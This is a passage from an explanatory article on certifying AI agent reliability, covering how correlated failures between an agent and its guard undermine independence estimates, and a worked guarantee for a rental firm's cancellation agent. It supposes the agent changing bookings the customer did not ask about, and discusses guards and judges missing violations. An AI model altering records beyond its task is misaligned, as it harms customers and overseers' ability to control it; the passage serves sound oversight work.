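This is the union bound again. With the paper's illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 92%, it gives 77.0%, while multiplying under independence gives 78.7%. The difference is small because any one failure makes the system unsafe. If three layers each fail 0.1% of the time, both methods give a combined failure rate of almost exactly 0.3%. But for a guard that has to catch the agent's errors, assuming independence changed the result by a factor of 100. Bensalem and colleagues write that shared failures make their bounds too pessimistic. This is true when every layer must hold, but shared failures between an agent and its guard make the independence estimate too optimistic.

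A second formula in the paper adds the rates at which each pair of layers fails together. It gives 83.0%, which is higher than the 82.6% from the paper's exact formula, so it is not a valid lower bound. This happens because the second formula counts a run as safe when all three layers fail.

The most informative version multiplies conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the second layer holds given that the first did. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities and the joint failure rates are hard to estimate, because the steps of a run depend on one another and several layers may use the same model. They call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". The estimates must also be redone whenever the model changes.

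*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* offers a partial solution. It measures how often components succeed together, then computes the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements and their sampling error. For one four-stage system, more joint measurements raised the guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41%. The paper also proves that fitting a standard model of dependence can produce an interval that narrows around the wrong value as the data grow.

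### A guarantee written out in full

A reader can use a bound only if its publisher specifies the protected state, the unit, the test distribution, the version of the agent, the judge's error, the confidence level and the conditions that void the bound. The rental firm's statement might read as follows (the test results are invented for this example).

> In at most 0.075% of runs, our agent changes a protected booking, meaning any booking except the one the customer asked to cancel. We have 95% confidence in this bound, so our procedure gives too low a figure in at most 5% of repetitions of the whole test. A run is one cancellation request, from the customer's message to the agent's last action, and it counts as a violation if the agent changes a protected booking at any moment or sets off such a change within the next seven days. We tested version 3.2 of the agent, which comprises the provider's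 model of 1 October 2026 and our prompt, tools, permissions and guard. We drew 10,000 different requests at random from those we received between January and September 2026, ran each once on a freshly restored copy of our systems, and moved the clock forward seven days. Two runs contained violations. Our judge is a program that compares every change with the one a clerk listed in advance. It caught 490 of 500 planted violations, and clerks read every run it flagged. The bound allows for missed violations, but not enough if real ones are harder to catch than planted ones. The database stops the agent from deleting bookings or changing more than one per request. We copy the database every hour to an account the agent cannot reach, and keep the copies for 90 days. The bound is void if anyone changes any part of the agent, if another agent gains access to the bookings, or if customers with two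 or more bookings send more than 1% of requests, their share in the test. It expires on 31 May 2027. It does not cover messages written to cause a violation, and it assumes that the agent behaves on live systems as it did in the test. To check this assumption, clerks review 50 finished runs a day, chosen at random, and we will withdraw the bound if they find six or more violations in the first 3,000.

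The firm gets 0.075% by dividing an upper bound of 0.072% on the rate of detected violations by a lower bound of 96.3% on the judge's sensitivity, each computed at 97.5% confidence. If the true rate were exactly 0.075%, six or more violations in 3,000 runs would occur about 3% of the time, so the firm would seldom withdraw a correct bound.

At 50,000 runs a year, the bound allows for about 38 violations. Because the database limits the agent to one booking per request, the violations would affect about 38 bookings and cost about $3,800 to put right. The firm can compare those 38 bookings with the number of wrong bookings its clerks cancel now.
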